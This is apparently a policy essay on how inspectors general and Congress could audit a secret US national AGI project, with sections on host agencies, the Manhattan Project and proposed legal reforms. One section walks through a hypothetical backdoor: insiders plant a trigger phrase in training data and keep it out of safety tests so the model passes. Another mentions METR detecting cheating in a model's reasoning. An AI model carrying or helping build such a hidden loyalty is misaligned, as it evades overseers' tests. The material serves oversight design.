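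Pressure can also come from the White House. The NRC noted that a February 2025 executive order extended White House review of regulations to independent agencies such as the NRC. Inspectors in a national AGI project might be applying safety standards that the White House approved while pressing for faster results.

Resident inspectors work for a regulator that can order a plant to shut down. An IG's staff in an AI laboratory could turn only to the agency head for such an order, and the agency head may be in charge of the program.

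### Continuous review of logs

Auditors could instead read a program's logs as they accumulate, using software to pick out the suspicious ones. METR tried something similar before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's written reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be deliberately doing badly on tests. METR also drew some of its confidence from OpenAI's answers to a checklist.

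Reading logs from a separate office should make auditors less likely to befriend the engineers. But the agency would still control the logs and could cut off access, as Immigration and Customs Enforcement did with its database. A manager could also leave out the logs from one set of servers, or provide an AI reviewer that came from the same developer as the audited system and missed the same things.

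Continuous review is probably the best of these methods for a fast program, especially if the IG can issue an alert within days of finding a problem. It still wouldn't stop a theft that takes an afternoon. If software detected someone copying weights to an outside network, the program's own security staff could cut the connection, while an IG would have to find an official willing to order it.

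## Which inspector general would oversee a national AGI project?

It depends on which part of the government runs the project. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies have inspectors general (IGs) with experience with secret programs, but an agency head can stop their audits. The Energy Secretary can't stop an audit but can withhold some of the secret information needed for it. A new agency would have an IG only if Congress provided one. The Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House staff, has no IG.

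### Five possible hosts

| Host | Inspector general | Who appoints the IG | Can the agency head stop an audit? | Who in Congress would hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Defense IG | President, with Senate approval | Yes | Armed services and other appropriate committees |
| Intelligence agency | Intelligence Community IG and usually the agency's own | President, with Senate approval, except at two defense agencies | Yes | Intelligence committees, plus armed services if the Defense Secretary stops an agency's own IG |
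| Energy Department | Energy IG | President, with Senate approval | No, but the Secretary can withhold some information | Congress, through the IG |
| New agency | None until Congress provides one | Congress would decide | Congress would decide | Congress would decide |
| Executive Office of the President | None | Nobody | There would be no audit to stop | Nobody |

The Defense IG has the most power to compel testimony, because it can subpoena former officials and engineers. But the Secretary of Defense could almost certainly find grounds to prohibit an audit of an AGI project.

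If an intelligence agency ran the project, Congress would hear of a prohibition sooner, and at least two IGs could usually claim authority to review it. But neither the Intelligence Community IG nor the CIA's could compel an engineer who had left to testify. At the Defense Intelligence Agency or the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the IG would also owe their job to the director in charge of the project.

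The Energy Department has the supercomputers and long experience guarding nuclear secrets. Contractors run nearly all of its national laboratories, so most of the project's engineers would probably be contractors' employees, whom the Energy IG generally can't force to give interviews. Another agency might also pay a laboratory to do the work, an arrangement that the Energy IG's 2024 AI audit left out.

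Congress would have the most freedom if the project were housed in a new agency. It could create a Senate-confirmed IG and leave out any power to stop the IG's audits, though it has usually included such a power for agencies that keep many secrets. Even a well-designed office would start with no staff read in to the project, and the Senate might take months to confirm its head. If the President set up the project by executive order inside an existing department, that department's IG would cover it.

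A national AGI project would be hardest to audit if the Executive Office ran it, because no department's IG has jurisdiction there, as the Signal evaluation showed. The project would still need computers, contracts and people from other agencies, and those agencies' IGs could examine their own agency's part. They might discover that a laboratory had trained a model because the White House told it to, but they couldn't audit the people who gave the instructions.

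### The Manhattan Project

The Army's Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, predated statutory inspectors general. Congress was the main outside check, and hardly anyone in Congress knew what the project was.

At first the War Department paid for the work with money Congress had approved for other military purposes. By 1944 it needed new funds, so Secretary of War Henry Stimson arranged secret briefings for congressional leaders. *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010) names seven members who knew the secret: the Speaker of the House, the party leaders in both chambers, and the two senior members of the Senate subcommittee on military appropriations. The House leaders agreed to tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee that certain items "should not be questioned".

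The Manhattan Project's 1944 funding request was for $800 million, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson. It went into a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers of Congress and found no real discussion of the bill's contents.

Senator Harry Truman was one of two members of Congress who came close to finding out more. He led a committee on waste in war spending, and in 1943 he became suspicious of a plant near Pasco, Washington. Stimson asked Truman to trust him, and Truman put off the inquiry until after the war. The War Department also refused to let Truman's committee visit the site. Truman learned what the plant was for only after he became President in April 1945.

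Representative Albert Engel, a Republican who paid for his own trips to look for waste at military sites, was harder to put off. In a memo to Stimson, Under Secretary of War Patterson (1945) described a meeting that February with Engel and two colleagues. Engel threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson, who supervised some of the money, told them he didn't know the nature of the project himself.

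Patterson proposed showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he expected to satisfy Engel "for the time being". Even if those figures were accurate, Engel could not have learned from them what the plants made. An AI project could similarly give an auditor honest accounts of its buildings and electricity without explaining its training runs. Engel eventually visited the Manhattan Project's site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but Edmondson found no record of what he thought of it.

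Two weeks before the memo, Patterson had asked a House subcommittee for permission to move more money to the project. He told its members that the project had already cost $1.2 billion and declined to answer several other questions. The members did not object.

This arrangement had some merit. Leaders of both parties knew about the bomb and supported it, so the War Department had not simply deceived Congress. Germany and Japan never learned the secret. But Soviet spies did, while Truman and Engel were being turned away, and the project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations (Aftergood, 2014). Keeping elected overseers out evidently did much less for security than the War Department hoped.

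The Manhattan Project also shaped later secret programs. Aftergood credits it with establishing or refining compartments, hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress. The law now requires some notice, but normally only eight members of Congress learn the details of a waived special access program. Statecraft gives the same number for those who knew about the bomb money. The biggest change since 1945 is probably that an IG might also have a right to see the program.

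### What the proposals say about oversight

People who want a new Manhattan Project for AI have said little about who would audit it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He wanted a sound chain of command and largely trusted America's existing checks and balances, but he did not propose a particular auditor.

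That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk reported that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. The commission wanted Congress to provide money and broad contracting authority, and the Pentagon to help speed up the project. The recommendation had no provision for audits.

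Congress does not seem to have created a national AGI project. The nearest thing so far is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The mission involves training large scientific models and building AI agents on the Energy Department's supercomputers, but it isn't an AGI project, and much of it is public.

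The order divides responsibility between two of the hosts in the table. The Energy Secretary carries out the mission and can appoint a senior political official to run it day to day, while the President's science adviser provides "general leadership". The Energy IG can therefore examine what the laboratories do, but not how the science adviser chose their priorities.

The order does not mention inspectors general, audits or Congress. The Secretary must report once a year to the President, through the science adviser and the White House budget director, and the first report was due by 24 November 2026. The report must cover matters such as the system's capabilities, users and scientific results, but the Federal Register text does not specifically require it to cover accidents or failed safety tests. The order can't override the Energy IG's statutory powers, so the omission does less harm than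 it would at an institution with no IG. But if an AGI project copied the order and moved the work into the White House, it would have no auditor.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a civilian board of technical experts that, unlike an IG, could stop the project's work. Congress would give the board legal authority to approve or block major decisions. Engineers would have to convince a supermajority of the board that a model was safe before it could move to its next stage, such as use inside the project.

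Hastings-Woodhouse also wanted a specialized internal audit team "beyond standard government oversight" and a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Engineers would report on their models at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. The reports would go to the board, senior executive branch officials and the two internal teams, but not to an IG, who would have to know the reports existed and ask for them. If the internal auditors answered to the project's managers, they would have much the same weakness as the CIA's IG office before 1989.

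*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. It recommends, among other things, checking models for hidden loyalties and building up the technical skills of overseers in Congress and the executive branch.

Forethought, which published their report, later posted *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. The post proposes that somebody write a template for a "coup-proof" government AI project, with mandatory external audits and oversight that works despite classification. It also suggests giving GAO more capacity to audit AI in national security and making it easier for whistleblowers to talk to Congress, but it doesn't mention IGs.

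The post's author expects the government to design such a project during a crisis, when officials tend to use whatever plan already exists. That seems right. If a crisis came now, officials could copy the Manhattan Project or the Genesis order, and neither includes an auditor.

### A model with a secret loyalty

Suppose the director of a national AGI project and two trusted engineers secretly train a model to put the director's instructions above everyone else's and the law. They add to the training data a few thousand examples in which the model obeys whoever gives a certain phrase. They leave the phrase out of the safety tests, so the model passes. The project then uses the model to help train the next one, which may end up with the same loyalty.

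A third engineer notices that one batch of training data has no recorded source, and that a training run used more computing time than anyone had approved. The engineer can't prove what the model will do, and an IG might not have to, at least at first. Auditors could compare the approved runs with the computing records, and ask who supplied the data and why nobody had documented it. They could do this without guessing the phrase, which even skilled testers might never find.

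At the Defense Department, the engineer could complain to the Defense IG. If the project had nothing to do with intelligence, no statute would set a deadline for the complaint to reach Congress. The IG could take the logs from the contractor and, if one of the two trusted engineers resigned, subpoena that engineer's testimony. The Secretary might suspend the model the same day, but a Secretary who was part of the scheme could prohibit the audit, and the armed services committees might wait up to 60 days for the reasons.

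An engineer at an intelligence agency could use the urgent concern procedure, the fastest formal route to Congress at any of the five hosts. It should get a credible complaint to the intelligence committees within about three weeks. But because the model has passed its tests, the IG might decide that a missing data record is weak evidence. In that case, the engineer would have to wait for the Director's instructions before going to the committees, as the employee who complained about Tulsi Gabbard did for months. Even if the model obeyed the Director, the statute would leave the matter with the Director.

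The Energy IG would have no such timetable, but could open an audit that the Secretary had no power to stop. If the model had learned nuclear weapons secrets, the Secretary could withhold the weights and the training data. The computing records might contain no such secrets, in which case the auditors could still use them to discover the unapproved run. They would have trouble finding out what the run was for if both engineers had left and refused to talk.

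The engineer might hesitate to complain at all. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the law protecting contractors' employees covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Such a danger could be hard to show if the model had so far behaved perfectly. The law also covers abuses of authority connected with a contract, which might fit this case better. But the law doesn't protect people who work for the intelligence agencies.

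The outcome at a new agency would depend on the law that created it. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the engineer could ask for a review by a panel that might include internal auditors, and could stay anonymous by sending someone else to argue the case. Any staff member could also have a training run paused, but that wouldn't help if the run had finished. The board could block use of the model until somebody explained the missing records. The board would need to be independent of the director, who would otherwise help judge their own model.

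In a project run from the Executive Office, the engineer would have no IG to go to. If the engineer were on loan from the National Security Agency, that agency's IG might take the complaint and ask what the agency's own staff and computers had been doing, but White House officials could claim privilege, as they did in the JEDI review. As an intelligence employee, the engineer might still be able to send Congress an urgent concern if the project counted as an intelligence activity.

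If any of these IGs found the secret loyalty, someone with authority over the project would have to withdraw the model, restore a version from before the secret training, and check every later model it had helped to train. That is feasible if only the director is involved, since the agency head and the President would both have a strong interest in removing a model that obeyed a subordinate instead of them. If the agency head is involved, the IG has to persuade the President or Congress to act. A model secretly loyal to the President would be much harder to deal with, because the President can dismiss both the agency head and any IG with jurisdiction. Congress would then have to act on its own, perhaps with only one engineer's account and a few computing records as evidence.

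## What legal changes would strengthen the check?

The two most promising changes would give the inspector general (IG) access to a secret program before it starts, and make an agency head's order to stop an audit expire unless the agency head renews it. Neither change limits the President's power to dismiss officials, so *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court's 2026 decision on removal, shouldn't threaten them much. Protecting IGs from dismissal, which reformers have sought for years, has become much harder.

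### Protection from dismissal

After President Trump dismissed Michael Atkinson in 2020, a group of former IGs asked Congress to pass a law protecting IGs from removal. Their letter, published by the Project on Government Oversight as *Former Inspectors General Call on Congress to Pass Overdue Reforms*, cited eight senators from both parties who thought a President should remove an IG only for "clear evidence of wrongdoing or failure to perform the duties of the office". *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General* (Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman, 2026) also proposed removal only for cause, along with fixed terms and a ban on punitive budget cuts.

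The traditional objection to limiting the President's power to remove IGs is that a President might be stuck with one who was simply bad at the job. Since *Slaughter*, the bigger problem is that courts would probably strike down such a limit for Senate-confirmed IGs. A fixed term would survive, but it doesn't protect IGs if the President can end it early.

The scope of the decision is still in some doubt. A writer for Lawfare read the 191 pages of *Slaughter* and its companion case, *Trump v. Cook*, twice and still wasn't sure what reasoning the Court had adopted. At a panel in September, Mark Greenblatt, the former Interior Department IG, mentioned a law professor's argument that *Cook* might protect IGs, according to Government Executive's *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* (2026). That argument seems unlikely to succeed, because the Court relied on the Federal Reserve's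 unusual history.

Greenblatt also suggested automatic cuts to an agency's funding if a President improperly fires its IG. He acknowledged that this would give a President who wanted to shrink the agency "a great backdoor way to do it". This risk matters less for a national AGI project, since a President in a hurry to build AGI would be unlikely to want its funding cut. A court might still object that Congress was punishing the President for using a constitutional power.

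Requiring longer notice before a removal is a weaker idea. Judge Ana Reyes refused to reinstate the IGs dismissed in 2025 partly because they stood to lose only 30 days of work. If the law had required six months' notice, they would have lost more, and a court might have been more willing to reinstate them. But the President would have to keep an unwanted official for six months, which would make the rule more vulnerable under *Slaughter*.

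### Protecting the work instead

Congress could accept that Presidents will dismiss IGs, and try to protect the audits those IGs leave unfinished. The Congressional Research Service notes that a President's removal notice must disclose any open or completed inquiry into the IG. It would be more useful for Congress to know which inquiries the IG was conducting.

A law could require an IG's office to send Congress a classified list of its open reviews on the day the IG leaves, and to preserve all the evidence from them. The next IG could close a listed review only after explaining why in writing. For a compartmented program, the list would go to the few members already entitled to know about it. No bill now before Congress seems to propose this. The main objection is that a new IG should be free to drop a predecessor's weak cases, but having to explain the decision is a small burden. The President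 could still remove any IG, so *Slaughter* should not be an obstacle.

Under the Inspector General Act, an IG names a "first assistant" in advance, who automatically becomes acting IG when the post falls vacant. The President can choose someone else after giving Congress 30 days' notice, but that person must have worked in an IG's office for at least 90 of the previous 365 days. Congress could end the President's power to choose and let the career deputy serve until the Senate confirms a successor. It could also write the same rule into the separate statutes for the CIA and Intelligence Community IGs.

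Eichenthal and colleagues propose that the Senate also confirm deputy IGs, who would take over when the IG's post is vacant. This would give an acting IG more standing, but a confirmed deputy could be another political ally of the President. A career deputy may also be harder to dismiss. According to Lawfare, a federal judge in Virginia upheld some removal protections after *Slaughter* in a case involving a member of the Senior Executive Service, the civil service's upper management. Many deputy IGs belong to the same service. Even so, the administration could argue that a President must be able to choose who exercises an IG's powers during a vacancy.

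### Prohibitions that expire

An agency head's order to stop an audit now lasts until the agency head lifts it. Congress could make each order expire after 30 days unless the agency head personally renews it and sends the committees and the IG a new statement of reasons. If the order expired, the IG could resume the audit.

Monthly renewal would have caused little trouble in the one case GAO found in 2009. Attorney General Janet Reno's order delaying the report on cocaine trafficking lasted almost six months, so she would have had to renew it five times, but she had a good reason throughout. An agency head who only wanted to avoid embarrassment would have to repeat a weak excuse every month, giving committee members more chances to question it.

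A Secretary could still renew the order indefinitely with a form letter. Congress could forbid renewals after, say, six months unless the President signs them. It can't give a committee the power to reject a renewal, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can override executive decisions only by passing a law.

*Slaughter* doesn't directly affect an expiry date on prohibitions, but a future administration might cite the case's reasoning to argue that the President can order any IG to stop, whatever the statute says. The expiry proposal doesn't seem to have a sponsor in Congress.

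### Access as a condition of funding

The National Security Agency's IG waited ten months for access to the warrantless surveillance program. Congress could prevent similar delays by forbidding an agency to spend money on a new compartmented program until its head certifies that the IG has been given access. The certificate should also cover a minimum number of the IG's staff, including someone who can test a model. Otherwise, the agency could give access to the IG alone and leave the office unable to do an audit.

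For a special access program, the IG's certificate could accompany the notice that the defense committees already receive before the program starts. Just Security's *Should Inspectors General be Moved to the Legislative Branch?* reports that Congress has also used funding for the Commerce Department's general counsel as leverage to make the department give its IG records it had threatened to withhold.

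The rule would create a small security risk, because it would add perhaps half a dozen cleared people to a program that may employ thousands. Evasion is a bigger problem, because managers could start an AI project inside an existing compartment and say that nothing new had begun. The law would therefore also need to cover major changes to existing programs.

A President could also argue, based on *Department of the Navy v. Egan* rather than *Slaughter*, that the Constitution lets him decide who sees national security secrets, whatever conditions Congress puts on the program's funding. Congress would have a fairly good answer, since it doesn't have to fund the program at all. There seems to be no bill on this either.

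### Subpoenas for testimony

The IGs' council still wants Congress to let every IG compel testimony, although the last attempt failed in 2022. For secret AI programs, the most valuable step would be the narrower one of amending the CIA and Intelligence Community statutes to give those two IGs this power, which the Defense IG already has.

Opponents worry that an IG could harass private citizens or disrupt a prosecution. Requiring IGs to notify the Attorney General in advance, as the Defense IG already must, would address much of the concern about prosecutions.

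*Slaughter* wouldn't prevent Congress from letting IGs order private citizens to testify, but that power would weaken their claim to protection from removal. The Congressional Research Service quotes the majority as holding that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties", so an IG with the power looks more like an executive officer than one who only writes reports. But an IG who only writes reports learns less, and protection from removal may be out of reach anyway, so Congress should probably choose the subpoenas.

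### A special inspector general for one project

If a national AGI project drew on several departments, each department's IG could examine only part of it. Congress has dealt with similar problems by creating special IGs, who follow a program across agencies for a limited time.

The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction could examine all federal reconstruction spending there, while the Defense Department's IG could examine only that department's share. The President appointed the Afghanistan IG without Senate confirmation. Special IGs report quarterly, twice as often as ordinary IGs, and must include a detailed statement of what the programs they oversee have spent. According to the Congressional Research Service, no special IG is operating now.

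An inspector general (IG) for an AGI project could have its own budget, staff who work inside the project, and a right to test the models. Congress could leave out any power to prohibit the IG's audits. It should tie the office's end date to the closure of the project, because an office with a fixed end date might close while engineers were still training models. The statute should also spell out the IG's powers in full. Earlier statutes often borrowed parts of the Inspector General Act by reference, and lawyers can disagree about whether later improvements to the act apply.

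The main objection to a new office is the time it would take to set up. It would have to find a head, hire people who understand frontier models and get them access to the program. If Congress waited until the project existed to create the office, the developers could finish several models before it was ready. The office would also have only one project to audit, so it might exaggerate problems to justify itself or grow too close to the engineers.

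*Slaughter* doesn't stop Congress from creating such an office, but the President could dismiss its head at will. He might also try to control what it tells Congress. According to Just Security, Trump asserted in his first term that the special IG for pandemic recovery could not report obstruction to Congress without "presidential supervision".

Congress could require a lead IG for an AGI project, chosen from the existing IGs. For some overseas military operations, one IG from the Defense Department, the State Department or the US Agency for International Development leads and coordinates the work of all three. This arrangement would be cheaper and faster to set up than a new office, but the lead IG couldn't fill gaps in the others' authority, such as the lack of any IG for the White House.

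### An auditor in the legislative branch

Just Security proposes a more radical response to the dismissals, moving IGs from the executive branch to Congress, perhaps with GAO as coordinator. GAO has been independent of the executive departments since Congress created it in 1921. President Woodrow Wilson vetoed an earlier version of the law because he thought he should be able to fire GAO's head, the Comptroller General, but his successor, Warren Harding, signed the 1921 law.

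The President nominates the Comptroller General from a list that congressional leaders recommend, and the Senate confirms the choice. The Comptroller General serves a single 15-year term and can't be dismissed by the President, though Congress can remove them for cause by a joint resolution after notice and a hearing. Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, which gave Trump the chance to nominate someone who would outlast him in office by more than a decade.

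Moving IGs to the legislative branch would give them this independence, but they would probably lose the power to make arrests and carry out search warrants. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't give executive powers to an official it can remove. IGs would also lose their place inside the agency, where they can often read files directly instead of asking someone to send them. If they sought access to a compartmented program, a President would have a stronger argument for refusing because they would be outsiders.

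The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has had trouble overseeing intelligence agencies. It can normally sue an agency that withholds records, but not when the records concern activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It largely gave up auditing the CIA in the early 1960s, after the agency restricted its access. In 1988 the Justice Department argued that Congress had left intelligence oversight to the intelligence committees, not GAO.

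Senator Daniel Akaka introduced bills from 2006 onward to confirm GAO's right to audit intelligence agencies, but none became law. In 2010 the House backed wider access, but the Obama administration threatened a veto, and Congress settled for ordering the Director of National Intelligence to write a directive on GAO access. The directive, issued in 2011, told agencies to cooperate with GAO but generally excluded "core" intelligence work from its reviews, including collection, analysis and counterintelligence. A secret AI model that analyzed intercepted messages would fall within that exception.

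GAO would therefore be a good second auditor for a project at the Defense or Energy Department, where its access is better and the agency head can't prohibit its audits, but a poor replacement for the Intelligence Community IG unless Congress changed the law on access. *Slaughter* probably doesn't threaten GAO as long as the office only investigates and reports.

### The bills in Congress

The bill that has advanced furthest in 2026 would weaken IGs' independence. In July the House Oversight Committee approved the Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General Oversight Act, which would abolish the Council of the Inspectors General a year after becoming law. The full House does not seem to have voted on it.

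The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9725* (2026) would give many of the council's duties to the director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The director would set standards for IGs' inspections and for training their staff, run the website that publishes their reports, and plan reviews that involve more than one agency. GAO would still write the standards for audits.

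The director would also mediate disputes over which IG should do a review, except those that the Intelligence Community IG's statute covers. For example, if the Defense and Energy IGs disagreed about who should audit a shared AI project, the director, a White House official, would mediate.

The bill's supporters are right to complain about the delays and poor screening that GAO found at the council's Integrity Committee. The Republican lawmakers wrote on 1 July, in the House Oversight Committee's *Comer, Sessions, Higgins, Biggs Continue Oversight of CIGIE Following GAO Report* (2026), that these failures forced them to consider "all options". But the bill abolishes the Integrity Committee without giving its investigations to anyone else.

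Opponents include 15 former IGs, who signed POGO's *Former IGs to Congress*. CREW and other nonprofits pointed out that OMB kept the council closed for 48 days in 2025 and has since released its money one quarter at a time. They also argued that someone must be able to hear complaints about IGs who defer to their agencies. They cited Defense IG Platte Moring, whose office wouldn't investigate a matter that the Secretary had decided not to pursue.

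At the September panel, Allison Lerner, a former IG of the National Science Foundation, suggested moving the Integrity Committee's work to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower complaints. She also wanted Congress to fund the council directly so that it would not have to collect money from each IG. Greenblatt agreed that the Integrity Committee should leave the council, but warned that a partisan could lead the Office of Special Counsel. Trump removed its previous head in 2025, before the five-year term ended.

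Two Democratic proposals take the opposite approach. The *Integrity in Government Act of 2025* would create an IG in the Executive Office of the President and limit the grounds for removing certain IGs. The new IG would fill the largest gap in oversight of a project run from the White House, but the removal limits would probably fail under *Slaughter*. In January 2026, Senator Tammy Duckworth announced a bill to restrict the nomination of current and former political appointees as IGs (Pecorin, 2026, *Democratic senator's bill would prevent political appointees from serving as an IG*). It would address the worry about Secretaries' former advisers becoming their auditors, though it might also exclude some good candidates. Neither bill seems likely to pass a Republican Congress.

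The annual defense and intelligence authorization acts are a more realistic way to pass these changes. Congress used them to tighten the rules for removing inspectors general in December 2022 and to let former employees report urgent concerns in December 2024. A President is less likely to veto a small provision on inspectors general when it is in the same bill as the military's budget priorities.

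### What would work without a willing Congress

Congress has to pass any statutory change, but the change's value then depends on whether it still works if later members lose interest or belong to a party that won't challenge the President. Executive Functions calls IGs' existing removal protections "super-thin" and attributes much of IGs' independence to Congress's past willingness to defend them.

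| Change | What happens if Congress passes it and then does nothing |
|---|---|
| Limits on removal, or longer notice | A dismissed IG has to rely on the courts |
| Automatic funding cuts | The agency loses money, provided OMB applies the cut |
| Preservation of open work and succession by a career deputy | The staff keep the evidence and continue the audit |
| Expiring prohibitions | The audit resumes unless the agency head renews the order |
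| Access as a condition of funding | The program can't lawfully spend money until the IG is admitted |
| Testimonial subpoenas | The IG can question former officials, but needs the Justice Department if they refuse |
| Special IG | The office works until its money or its term runs out |
| Wider access for GAO | GAO can report what it finds, but can't make anyone act on it |

The executive branch could make a few of these improvements without new legislation. The Deputy Secretary of Defense could give the Defense IG access to every special access program. The Director of National Intelligence could rewrite the directive on GAO. An agency's contract with a developer could include a right to test the model, and an agency head could promise in writing not to prohibit audits of an AGI project. Later officials could cancel most of these arrangements as easily as their predecessors made them, though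 a signed contract would be harder to undo.
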